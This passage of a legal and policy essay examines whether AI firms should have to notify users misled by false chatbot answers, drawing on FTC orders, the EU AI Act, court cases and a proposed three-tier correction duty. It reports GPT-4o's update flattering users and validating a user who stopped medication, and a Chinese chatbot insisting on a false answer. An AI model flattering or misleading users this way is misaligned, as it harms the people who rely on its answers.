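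This was a good public notice, but it left users to work out whether it concerned them. Someone who had stopped visiting the forum could easily have missed it, and people who had argued with accounts that Reddit had already removed could not find those accounts on the list. Press coverage must have reached some of these users, and Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) noted that the post drew about 1,500 comments. It is unclear how many of the people whose views had changed ever found out.

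In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst said that researchers who study people without their consent are usually expected to tell them as soon as possible, explain why they did it and let them withdraw their data. The Zurich team did not meet this standard, even though finding the participants would have been fairly easy. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team later decided not to publish its results.

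### How many of 40,000 voters would change their minds?

Suppose a chatbot has wrongly told 40,000 unregistered voters that it is too late to register, and the firm discovers this two weeks before Election Day. It could email these users, or show them a notice when they next open the same chat or start a new one. The calculation below multiplies together the share of people who get through each step.

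| Step | Email | Notice in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The firm can identify the user | 60% (assumed): 24,000 | 60% (assumed): 24,000 |
| The message reaches her in time | 85% (measured): 20,400 | 50% (assumed): 12,000 |
| She opens or reads it | 17% (measured): 3,468 | 60% (assumed): 7,200 |
| She stops believing the false deadline | 49.4% (measured): about 1,700 | 49.4% (measured): about 3,600 |

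On these figures, the email corrects about 4% of the misled voters and the notice about 9%. If the firm used both, and people who read one were no more or less likely to read the other, it would correct about 4,800 people, or 12%.

The measured shares all come from other settings. The delivery and opening rates are for class-action emails, and people may care more about their right to vote than about a small refund. An email can also arrive in time and sit unread until after Election Day. The last share comes from the imitation Facebook feed and is probably too low for something as uncontroversial as a registration deadline.

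The assumptions about the notice are mostly guesswork. But the email reaches only 14% of the users the firm can identify (85% of 17%), so the notice will do better if more than 14% of them both open the chatbot before the election and read the notice. That seems likely if most of them use the chatbot every week.

Better wording could make a large difference to the email. If the subject line gave the correct rule, and 40% of recipients read it without necessarily opening the message, about 4,000 people would change their minds instead of 1,700. (This assumes that a subject line is as convincing as a full correction, which is optimistic.)

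The firm could also show the correction to everyone in Nevada who opened the chatbot, without having to identify anyone. If people read this general notice as often as a personal one, it would correct about 5,900 of the 40,000. They would probably read it less often, but it would still correct as many people as the personal notice if 36% of those who saw it read it, compared with the 60% assumed above. For a simple voting rule, the general notice may be the better choice because it requires no search of private conversations and also reaches people without accounts.

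## What must an AI firm do today after its system has misled people?

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has a general law that requires an AI firm to tell users when its system has given them a false answer. The closest requirement in force is an order that made one American company email its subscribers about a false advertising claim. European rules on faulty AI systems mostly require firms to inform businesses and authorities. Courts have sometimes held firms responsible for their chatbots' answers, but in the best-known cases they awarded compensation or told the firm to stop, without requiring it to find other people it had misled. OpenAI and X voluntarily fixed their systems after two serious failures, but do not appear to have contacted affected users individually.

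| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who has to hear about the problem |
|---|---|---|
| FTC order against Workado | In force since August 2025 | The company's subscribers |
| EU incident reports for the most powerful AI models | In force since August 2025 | Authorities |
| EU corrective action for high-risk AI systems | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Distributors, deployers and authorities |
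| New York bill on chatbot liability | Not law | Nobody explicitly, but a firm that cures the harm avoids liability |
| State attorneys general's letter to 13 AI firms | A request without legal force | Users exposed to harmful answers |
| Italian order against OpenAI | A court annulled it in March 2026 | The general public |

### Workado's email to its customers

Workado, an Arizona company formerly known as Content at Scale AI, sells a tool for judging whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. It advertised the tool as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), testing showed that the model was right only about 53% of the time on non-academic AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that the model's training suited it only to academic writing, whereas Workado's customers were checking marketing copy. The FTC said when it announced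 the final order that Workado had claimed to have developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on August 21, 2025, forbids it to make accuracy claims without good evidence. The order also contains a fairly detailed notice clause:

- Workado must identify everyone who subscribed to its AI detection products, as far as its own records allow. The search continues for a year after the order.
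- It had 180 days, until February 17, 2026, to email the customers it had identified, and has 30 days to email anyone it identifies later.
- It must report, under penalty of perjury, how many customers it identified and how many it notified.
- If it fails to send the notices, the FTC can treat this as a continuing violation of the order.

These reports will show whether Workado sent the emails, but not how many customers opened them or what those customers now believe about the tool.

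The order also prescribes the wording of the email. Workado had to tell customers that it had claimed 98% accuracy, that according to the FTC it "didn't have proof," and that it had stopped making the claim. This is a notification and a retraction, but not a correction, because it leaves out the 53% figure. A customer who reads it learns to distrust the 98% figure but may still assume that the true one is around 90%. The email ends with the hope that customers will keep using the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing," which makes it partly an advertisement. Its subject line mentions a settlement about accuracy claims, so someone who reads only that line won't know what was wrong with the claims.

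Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to go further. One of them, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wanted Workado to publish the accuracy of its detection tools and remind customers that they could cancel their subscriptions. The FTC declined, saying the existing terms were adequate for the conduct it had alleged. The FTC's earlier summary of the settlement had said Workado would have to post the evidence for any accuracy claim on its website. The final order does not include that requirement, though one of its definitions still refers to it.

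The order is limited as a model for chatbots mainly because it corrects a claim about the product but not the answers the product gave. Suppose an editor stopped hiring a freelancer after the detector labeled her article as AI-written. The email gives the editor some reason to doubt that result, but it includes no advice to recheck older results, and the freelancer receives no notice. Workado does not have to identify which results were wrong. Because Workado agreed to the order, the FTC never had to show that customers' false belief would linger, which its two-part test for corrective advertising requires.

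British guidance deals more directly with wrong answers, but it covers only how to prevent more of them. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's consumer regulator, warns businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers. In one example, an AI agent keeps giving people wrong information about their cancellation rights, and the guidance recommends quickly refining the agent's prompts and workflows. It does not mention telling the customers who already have the wrong information, some of whom may be paying for a service they think they cannot cancel.

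### The Italian campaign that a court annulled

In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to inform the whole country through a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. The campaign was supposed to explain how ChatGPT uses personal data and what rights people have over that data. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that represented OpenAI, describes it as a media campaign about AI model training.

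The Garante alleged several violations of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), they included training models without a legal basis for using personal data, failing to report a data breach and failing to check users' ages. OpenAI had also allegedly failed to run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier, so the 2024 order was partly a second attempt to get one run.

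This campaign would not have corrected any of ChatGPT's answers. It was also aimed at the many people who had never used the chatbot, because a company can train a model on their personal data too. OpenAI could not have emailed those people, so a public campaign was a sensible way to reach them. A public campaign makes much less sense when a few thousand account holders have received the same wrong answer.

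On March 18, 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the fine and the campaign because the Garante was the wrong authority to impose them. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main European base. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish regulator recognized it as the company's EU base in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that ended before this recognition. The court held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland as soon as OpenAI had a recognized base there.

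The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law or whether the campaign was a suitable remedy. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. Even if the regulator orders a similar campaign, it would reach Italians several years after the events began in 2023, much as the tobacco statements reached Americans years late.

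### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. These include systems intended for screening job applicants or deciding university admissions, and safety components of certain products.

Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think such a system does not comply with the Act must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform its distributors and, where relevant, the deployers, the importers and its official representative in the EU. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

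Suppose a hiring tool misreads foreign qualifications and tells employers that qualified applicants lack a degree. The provider would have to repair the tool and inform the employers that use it. Article 20 does not require anyone to tell the rejected applicants, or to make sure that recruiters stop believing what the tool reported about them. It also does not require employers to reopen old decisions, though a conscientious employer might do so after hearing from the provider.

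Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of "recall", which covers getting an AI system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider can therefore recall a system completely while every false answer it gave remains in circulation.

A general chatbot that gives a voter the wrong deadline would probably fall outside Article 20. The Act classifies systems intended to influence elections or people's votes as high-risk, but an ordinary chatbot's provider does not intend it for that purpose.

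The duties have not started either. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*, they start on December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for those covered by EU product safety laws.

#### Reports of serious incidents

The Act has separate rules for serious incidents. An incident counts as serious if the AI system directly or indirectly causes one of the following:

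- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report such an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of infrastructure. The report goes to the national authorities, or to the European Commission's AI Office if the same firm developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action, but Article 73 does not mention telling users.

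This reporting duty formally began in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The duty will probably have little practical effect before then.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind behind the leading chatbots, already have a similar duty. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that providers of models that pose "systemic risks" must notify the AI Office and national authorities of serious incidents. If a chatbot's medical advice killed someone, the firm might have to report the death to them. But the reporting rule would not require the firm to warn other users who had received the same advice and could still be following it.

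A wrong voter registration deadline would rarely count as a serious incident. Voting is a fundamental right, but the definition requires a breach of an obligation under EU law, and it is hard to say which obligation a firm breaches when its chatbot gives a wrong date by accident.

#### Orders to warn users

The Act does let authorities go further in a particular case. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to use the corrective powers in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation against many of the firms that build both a model and the chatbot that runs on it. Those powers include ordering a firm to alert end users who are at risk. The text that Osborne Clarke reproduces also allows the AI Office to impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a firm's average daily turnover until the firm complies. Alternatively, a firm under investigation can offer commitments, which the AI Office may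 make binding and which could presumably include a promise to notify users.

This may be the strongest tool in European law for making an AI firm contact the people it has misled. A voter who believes a false deadline is arguably at risk until Election Day, so an alert before then could still help her. But the AI Office would first need to find that the firm had broken the Act, and not every false answer violates it. The AI Office must also send the firm its preliminary findings before making a formal decision. That safeguard is reasonable, but it makes a warning within a few days unlikely unless the firm cooperates.

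### Whether European product liability covers false information

New EU rules on defective products apply to products that firms put on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The rules treat software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the firm was negligent.

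The directive does not cover false information as such. Its introductory text, reproduced by Lexaris, distinguishes software from information, which is not a product, so product liability does not extend to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice likewise held in 2021 that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. A health column in the newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt.

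A chatbot's answer is harder to classify. A firm could argue that bad medical advice is information, whether a columnist or a chatbot gives it. The injured user could reply that the newspaper only carried the advice, whereas the chatbot's software produced it, so a dangerous answer is evidence that the software is defective. Some harm from conversation does seem to be covered, which helps the user's case. Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives the example of a chatbot that leads a user to harm herself.

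Only certain kinds of harm qualify, mainly injury (including psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. A voter who misses a deadline has suffered none of these. She might have a claim under national law instead, since the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves claims based on contract or fault to the member states. These rules may encourage a firm to warn users before anyone gets hurt, but the compensation they provide does not help someone who never learns that the answer was false.

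### New York's thirty-day cure

A New York bill has an Assembly version, the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025), and a Senate version, its *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025). Under the Senate version, a business that uses a chatbot in place of a human representative, or otherwise as its agent, could not disclaim liability for materially wrong or misleading information that causes a user financial loss or other demonstrable harm. But it would avoid this liability if it corrected the information and "substantially or completely cured the harm" within thirty days of receiving notice of it.

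The bill would cover the business that operates the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses its technology to that business. This rule makes sense for an airline or a bank, which knows its customers and can refund them. It is less clear whether OpenAI would count as using ChatGPT as its "agent" when the chatbot answers a general question about voting.

The incentive also has a gap, because the thirty days start only when the business receives notice of the harm. A firm that discovers an error in its own logs would have no deadline until somebody complained. If one customer did complain, the firm could protect itself against her claim by compensating her, without writing to the hundred others who had received the same answer. A firm can refund a fare within thirty days, but some harm cannot be cured, such as a voter missing an election. A separate clause on bodily harm, including self-harm,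 does not let a firm protect itself by curing the harm.

The bill is not law. Plural Policy's *S 5668* (2025) shows that the Senate version came close to a floor vote in March 2025 but went to the Rules Committee that June. BillTrack50's *NY S05668* (2025) lists its last action as a return to the committee on internet and technology on January 7, 2026. The Assembly version was also in committee, and an earlier version of the bill had failed in the previous legislature. New York passed other AI bills in June 2026, including one on companion chatbots and minors that MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) describes. The two-year session ends with 2026, so supporters of the thirty-day cure will probably have to reintroduce it.

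### What courts have decided

A false answer can hurt the user who relies on it or the person it describes. Courts have applied different rules to these two kinds of harm, and neither set of rules has led AI firms to tell users on any large scale that an answer was false.

#### Users who relied on an answer

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot said customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to a web page with the actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to give Moffatt a refund.

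Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

Before the case, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and promised to update the chatbot. The tribunal did not order the airline to look for other passengers who had received the same answer. Those passengers would at least have learned the truth when the airline turned down their claims.

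In a case that became public in January 2026, a Chinese court reached a different result for a general-purpose chatbot. A user had asked about a university and received false information about its campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the provider. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI system cannot make a binding promise on its provider's behalf, and that the provider was liable only if it was at fault. The court found no fault, partly because the provider had warned users that answers could be inaccurate, and no proof that the error had caused the user a loss.

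The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares to its own customer, and the airline could easily have made sure the answer was right, whereas the Chinese provider was answering questions on every subject. A wrong voting deadline is closer to the Chinese case, so a court that followed the same reasoning might well accept a standard warning as a defense.

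#### People whom an answer describes falsely

In September 2025 a regional court in Hamburg issued an interim injunction against xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. Grok had posted on X that Campact, a German campaign group, received much of its funding from taxpayers, which the group denied. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement and ordered the company not to repeat it, under threat of a fine.

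This protects Campact from the false claim reaching new readers, but it did not require xAI to tell people who had already read the claim that it was false. German law lets the victim of a false factual statement demand a retraction, but courts do not usually grant one in interim proceedings.

A little-noticed rule in the GDPR could require an AI firm to notify users whom its system misled about a person. People can require a company to correct false personal data about them. Under Article 19, the company must then tell each recipient of the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If a chatbot falsely told 300 users that a local candidate had taken a bribe, the candidate could argue that those users are recipients and that the firm must notify them.

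That reading is plausible but unsettled, and a firm would argue that searching its conversations takes disproportionate effort. The rule also protects only living people, so it could not help an organization such as Campact or correct a wrong registration deadline. Still, it is one of the few existing laws that might require a firm to notify the individuals who received a false statement.

### What OpenAI and X did on their own

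On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more flattering. In one widely shared example, the model congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In two published explanations, it admitted that the model had validated users' doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It also described how its tests had missed the problem.

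OpenAI fixed the problem quickly and explained it publicly with unusual frankness, but it does not appear to have told individual users that the answers they received in those days were unreliable. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and most had probably never read the company's blog. Someone who received extravagant praise on April 26 for a plan to quit a job would have found ChatGPT more restrained a few days later, with nothing to suggest that the earlier praise had been a malfunction.

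Flattery is a matter of degree, so finding the worst conversations would have been difficult. OpenAI could more easily have shown a notice to everyone who had used the model between those dates. The notice might have led some people to ask again before acting.

After President Biden left the presidential race on July 21, 2024, Grok, the chatbot on X, told users that the deadline for changing candidates on the ballot had already passed in nine states. This was false, and it implied that Kamala Harris could not appear on the ballot there. Election officials from five states complained in an open letter to Elon Musk that Grok had repeated the error for more than a week, until July 31. X later changed Grok to direct people with election questions to Vote.gov, a government website.

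X does not appear to have written to the people who had asked before this change, although it was well placed to do so. Grok was then available only to paying subscribers, so X had an account for every direct user, and one sentence would have been enough to correct the false claim. When it was still called Twitter, the company had emailed Americans who had interacted with Russian propaganda accounts. But subscribers had shared screenshots of Grok's answer with a much larger audience, and only a public correction could have reached most of those people.

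In December 2025, 42 American state attorneys general asked 13 AI firms, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, to take the step that both companies left out. According to MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech*, they wanted firms to "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" exposed to potentially harmful "sycophantic or delusional outputs." They also asked for recall procedures and wanted firms to commit to changes by January 16, 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

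The letter creates no new duty, but the attorneys general can sue under their states' existing laws, and they warned that many chatbot conversations may already violate those laws. Their request covers flattery and delusion because they wrote the letter in response to suicides and other deaths. It would not cover an ordinary factual error, such as a wrong voting deadline, unless the chatbot was also agreeing with something the user already believed.

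## How should a duty to retract, notify and correct be designed?

A duty to correct should depend mainly on how much harm a false answer can still do. When an AI firm knows or should know that an answer could seriously harm the people who received it, it should have to tell them in time to prevent the harm, even if there are only a few of them. Trivial errors should not require the firm to contact anyone, even if millions of people read them. American law already has two partial models, one for people and companies that discover an earlier statement was false and one for manufacturers that discover a danger in products they have sold. An AI firm should have to make a specified effort to reach people and report how well it worked, but it should not usually have to continue until surveys show that the false belief has gone.

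### The duty to correct an earlier statement

Someone negotiating a deal in the United States may have to speak up on learning that something he told the other side is false. *Edwin Welsh v. William M. Mounger, II* describes an earlier case in which Guastella knew that the covenants he had recorded had important limitations but kept quiet. The court treated his silence as fraud in effect and said that someone in his position must disclose, before the deal closes, any information that corrects his earlier statements. This deadline makes sense because the other side can still change its mind until then.

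Securities law has a similar rule for companies that sell shares to the public. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine Company Inc*, Kanne (1995) explained that if a company makes a factual statement it believes and later discovers it was false, it must correct the statement within a reasonable time. Shareholders alleged that Cummins, a diesel engine maker, had announced in April 1989 that its new engines "were coming down on their cost curves." They said monthly warranty payments were meanwhile more than 50% higher than in the previous two years. Kanne let them pursue the claim that Cummins should have corrected the announcement.

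However, Kanne refused to recognize a duty to update, which would apply when later events make a company's forecast untrue. Robert Rosenblum, in a 1991 article that Kanne cites, also distinguishes statements that were misleading when made from accurate statements that later became misleading.

The same distinction would be useful for chatbots. The answer that Arizona voters had five business days to fix a ballot signature was right until the state changed the deadline, and wrong after that. A duty to correct would cover only answers given after the change. A duty to update would also cover earlier ones, so the firm would have to keep track of every law, price and timetable its chatbot had ever described. That seems too much to require, although a firm that hears about an important change could choose to tell recent users.

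Securities law is a weaker model in other ways. Courts have usually hesitated to hold companies liable for failing to correct a statement, according to Akin Gump's *The Duties to Correct and Update*. Shareholders must also prove a guilty state of mind, which an accidental chatbot error would not involve, though staying silent after discovering the error might. And a company can correct a false announcement by issuing another because investors follow its news, whereas people who have asked a chatbot about a deadline do not follow the news of the firm that made it.

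### The duty to warn after a sale

In July 2006, Roderick Jenks fell off the back of a golf car at a New Hampshire racetrack and suffered serious injuries. His wife sued Textron, which had made the car, partly for failing to warn about the danger after selling it. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the judge allowed this claim, using a test from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow. A seller has to warn if a reasonable seller would do so, which depends on four conditions:

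- The seller knows or reasonably should know about a substantial danger to people or property.
- The seller can identify the people who need a warning and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
- A warning can reach these people effectively, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Most of this test would work for chatbots with few changes. The unregistered Nevada voter does not know that the chatbot's answer was wrong, and she can act on a correction until Election Day. If she has an account, the firm can probably identify her. But the test covers only harm to people or property, so a legislature would have to extend it to cover harm to legal rights, such as losing a vote.

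Manufacturers dislike the duty to warn after a sale because it has no obvious end. *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003) quotes Henderson and Twerski, two law professors who helped write the Restatement, calling post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty." Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* points out that a manufacturer may learn of a danger decades after a sale and have no idea who now owns the product. An AI firm can more easily find the users it misled, at least those with accounts. Many false answers also stop being dangerous after a while, and the duty to correct them could end then.

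### What should trigger the duty?

A duty triggered by knowledge of an error alone would require a firm to notify users of every misspelled name and wrong date it found. Avaaz has proposed a similar rule for social media, under which platforms would send corrections to everyone who has seen a false post. This works better for posts that fact-checkers have chosen to investigate than for all the errors a chatbot firm might find in its logs.

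A second option is to count the people misled. A threshold of 1,000 people, for example, would be easy to apply and would spare most small firms. But it would require notices about a trivial error in a popular answer and none about a dangerous answer that only six people received.

Seriousness is the better trigger, although it requires more judgment. The 42 attorneys general who wrote to AI firms in December 2025 took this approach when they asked for notices about potentially harmful answers. The duty could have three tiers:

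- Serious errors could cost someone their health, their safety, a legal right or a lot of money. The firm should contact everyone it can identify.
- Moderate errors could waste someone's afternoon or a small sum, such as a wrong closing time for a museum. The firm should show a correction when the user next opens the chatbot.
- Trivial errors are unlikely to affect any decision. The firm should fix the system and, where this is easy, mark the old answer as wrong.

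The number of people misled should still affect how the firm corrects an error. It can telephone six people, but it needs an automated message to reach 40,000.

### Who should send the correction?

A firm that runs its own chatbot is both provider and deployer, so it should retract, notify and correct by itself. Assigning the duty is harder when, for instance, a pharmacy uses another company's model to answer its customers' questions. The pharmacy knows its customers, but if the duty falls on it alone, it may never learn that the model makes a particular mistake. If the duty falls on the provider alone, the provider may know about the mistake but not which customers to notify.

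Product law offers some support for giving the provider a lighter duty. In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc* (2018), Minnesota's supreme court held that a company whose motor was inside a ventilator had no duty to warn the ventilator's users about a possible fire hazard. New York's chatbot bill takes a similar approach to developers that only license their technology.

A complete exemption would be a mistake for AI, because the same model can give the same wrong answer to the customers of thousands of businesses. The provider should have to tell its deployers about a serious error, describe it precisely enough for them to search their records, and supply the corrected text. Each deployer should then contact its own customers. If the deployer caused the error, for example by giving the chatbot an outdated price list, it should both prepare the correction and contact the customers.

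### How quickly, and by which route?

The law could require a correction within a "reasonable time," as it does for securities, or set a deadline in days. A "reasonable time" standard leaves room for long delays. In *Fischer v. Kletz* (1967), in a New York federal court, an accounting firm certified a company's figures in March 1964. It discovered, presumably before the end of that year, that the figures were substantially false. It did not disclose this until May 1965. Anyone who bought shares between the discovery and the disclosure could have relied on figures that the accountants knew were wrong.

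A fixed time limit is clearer, but no single limit suits every error. New York's thirty days might be fine for a wrong refund policy but far too long for a wrong dose of medicine. For serious errors, the firm should have to act before the harm is likely to happen, or within a fixed limit of perhaps a week if it cannot tell when that is.

Sometimes a firm will know that an answer is wrong before it knows the right one. It should then quickly tell users which statement to stop relying on and send the correct information later. Waiting could do more damage than sending two messages.

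The best route also depends on the audience. Fair (2019) lists two FTC orders from the 1990s that used different routes. Unocal mailed notices to credit-card customers who had received its misleading advertisements, which it could do because it had a list of them. Eggland's Best had to print a correction about cholesterol on its egg packaging for a year. An egg producer has no list of the people it misled, but it can expect many of them to buy eggs again. An AI firm can often use both routes, by emailing the users it can identify and showing a notice to anyone who opens the chatbot.

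Public announcements are worth adding when an error affects a large group. In a survey about stolen or lost personal data, RAND researcher Ablon found that 44% of people who received a notice from the company had first learned of the breach elsewhere, such as from the news or their bank.

### What should the message contain?

The message should quote the false statement, withdraw it, give the true one, tell the user what to do now and link to a source she can check. Firms will probably resist the withdrawal most. Courts removed the admissions from both the Listerine and the tobacco corrections, in the tobacco case because the law the government used was meant only to prevent future violations. A new law could avoid part of this problem by stating that its purpose is to correct beliefs people already hold. Firms could still object on free-speech grounds, especially to statements about voting,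 so the required text should be short and strictly factual.

### Should the law require effort or results?

An effort standard measures what the firm does, such as how much it spends or how many messages it sends, while a results standard measures whether people have stopped believing the false claim. Effort is much easier to check, and a firm knows when it has finished, but it can meet an effort standard without informing many people.

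In the Doan's case, the FTC rejected the survey-based standard its lawyers wanted and instead required a year of corrections and a minimum advertising budget. A time limit alone might have achieved little, because Anthony cited an internal company document suggesting that Novartis might respond to an order by not advertising for three years. An AI firm could more easily evade a standard based on effort by sending every required email under the subject line "An update to our service," which few people would open.

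The FTC tried a results standard on the fruit drink Hawaiian Punch. Under a settlement following a 1973 complaint, the manufacturer had to disclose how much fruit juice the drink contained until surveys showed that the false belief had faded enough. *Affirmative Disclosure* reports that the false belief declined steadily across 11 surveys over the next nine years. By the end, the decline had met only one of the FTC's three criteria for ending the disclosure.

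It is hard to say whether this was a failure, because the disclosures may have been weak, or people may have had other reasons to think a drink with fruit on the label was mostly juice. A standard based on results would treat both cases alike, so a firm could remain under an order because of beliefs it could do little more to change.

#### Measuring and gaming the results

The parties in the Doan's case also argued at length about how to measure beliefs. In one of the company's surveys, people watched commercials before they were asked what they believed. Anthony gave the survey no weight because the answers might have reflected the commercials rather than what people already believed.

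An AI firm could get better evidence by surveying a random sample of users who had received the wrong registration deadline. It could ask them when registration closes, without first mentioning the error, and ask the same question of similar users who had received the right answer. The difference between the two groups' answers would show roughly how much of the false belief remained.

But the firm could make its correction look much more effective than it was. Suppose 1,000 people received a wrong answer and 600 of them still believe it. If the firm also surveys 4,000 people who never saw the answer, and 5% of them hold the same false belief, it will find 800 mistaken people out of 5,000. It could then report that only 16% of people are wrong, even though 60% of the people it misled still are. It could also survey only those who opened the correction, or question them seconds after they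 read it. An outside auditor should therefore choose the sample and write the questions.

Surveys are also slow. If the election is in two weeks, the results may arrive after it.

The law would probably work best if it required the firm both to make a minimum effort and to check quickly how many affected users had seen the correction. If fewer than half had seen it after two days, the firm would have to try another way of reaching them. The exact threshold is a guess, and regulators could adjust it as evidence came in. The firm would also have to survey users' beliefs and publish the results, but it would not face a penalty merely because some users remained unconvinced. A bad result would then require little more than another message, so the firm would have less reason to manipulate the figures.

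### Three errors that need different corrections

Suppose a chatbot makes three mistakes. Two weeks before Election Day, it tells 40,000 unregistered Nevada voters that it is too late to register. It tells six people to take 5 milligrams of a medicine when the right dose is 0.5 milligrams. And it tells 3 million people that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1936 instead of 1937.

| | Voting deadline | Drug dose | Bridge |
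|---|---|---|---|
| People misled | 40,000 | 6 | 3 million |
| Possible harm | A lost vote | Serious injury or death | Almost none |
| Time to act | Within a day or two | Immediately | No deadline |
| Main route | Email and a notice to everyone in Nevada | Every private route available | A mark on the old answer |
| The duty ends | On Election Day | When all six confirm, or the firm has tried everything | When the firm has fixed the system |

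The voting error needs a broad correction because it affects many people in the same way, and the right answer won't harm anyone else who reads it. The firm can put the correct rule in the subject line of an email and show it to everyone who opens the chatbot in Nevada. It cannot follow up with 40,000 people individually, so it must accept that some will never see the message.

With only six people to reach, the firm can ask each of them to confirm that they have read the correction and keep trying those who don't answer. This makes it the only one of the three cases where a results standard makes sense. A public notice would be a poor substitute because it would alarm many people who take the medicine correctly and might not reach the six. The email also needs to be more discreet than the one about voting. "Do not follow the dosing advice you received yesterday" is urgent and clear without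 telling anyone else in the household which medicine the user takes.

The bridge error misled 75 times as many people as the voting error, but hardly any of them will act differently because of it. If all 3 million spent ten seconds reading a notice, they would lose more than 8,000 hours in total. A few of them, such as someone writing a guidebook, may need the date, and a mark on the old answer would help them if they went back to check it.

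### Objections to the duty

People may start to ignore corrections if they receive too many, which is a good reason to limit the duty to serious errors. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 20 factual questions a week and 5% of the answers contain an error. If the firm found and reported every error, she would receive about one notice a week. If it reported only serious errors, and one error in 200 was serious, she would receive about one every four years. Even so, many people ignore the first notice they get, so firms should not rely on email alone.

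A duty that depends on knowledge could also reward a firm for not looking for errors. The Restatement's phrase "reasonably should know" partly addresses this. Three years before Jenks's fall, a lawyer wrote to Textron asking it to put a warning on the back of its golf cars, on behalf of the family of someone who had died after falling off the back of one. A Textron lawyer asked for more details but apparently did not pass the information on within the company, which began putting warnings there only in 2008. To prevent an AI firm from claiming ignorance in this way, a credible complaint to any part of the firm should count as knowledge and oblige it to search for other users who received the same answer.

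Large providers should also have to test their systems regularly on subjects where errors are dangerous. They should face lower penalties for errors they find and correct themselves. Some firms would still test as little as they could. Outside researchers can help by reporting the errors they find to the firms. For example, the groups that tested chatbots before the 2026 midterms could have reported each wrong deadline the chatbots gave.

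Searching conversations invades users' privacy, and a duty to correct should not become an excuse to store more conversations. Firms should have to search only what they already store, and the law should require them to delete the resulting list of users once they have sent the corrections. They should not have to search when a general notice would work nearly as well, as with a voting deadline. For the drug dose, most people would probably accept a search by software if it might save someone's life.

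Small businesses may struggle to afford to retract, notify and correct. Lens (2014), in *Warning*, makes a related argument about the duty to warn customers after a sale. Lens expects courts to hold small manufacturers liable more often than large ones, because the duty depends on whether the danger justifies the cost of warning, and a small manufacturer can warn its few customers more cheaply. Lens concludes that courts should reject this case-by-case duty.

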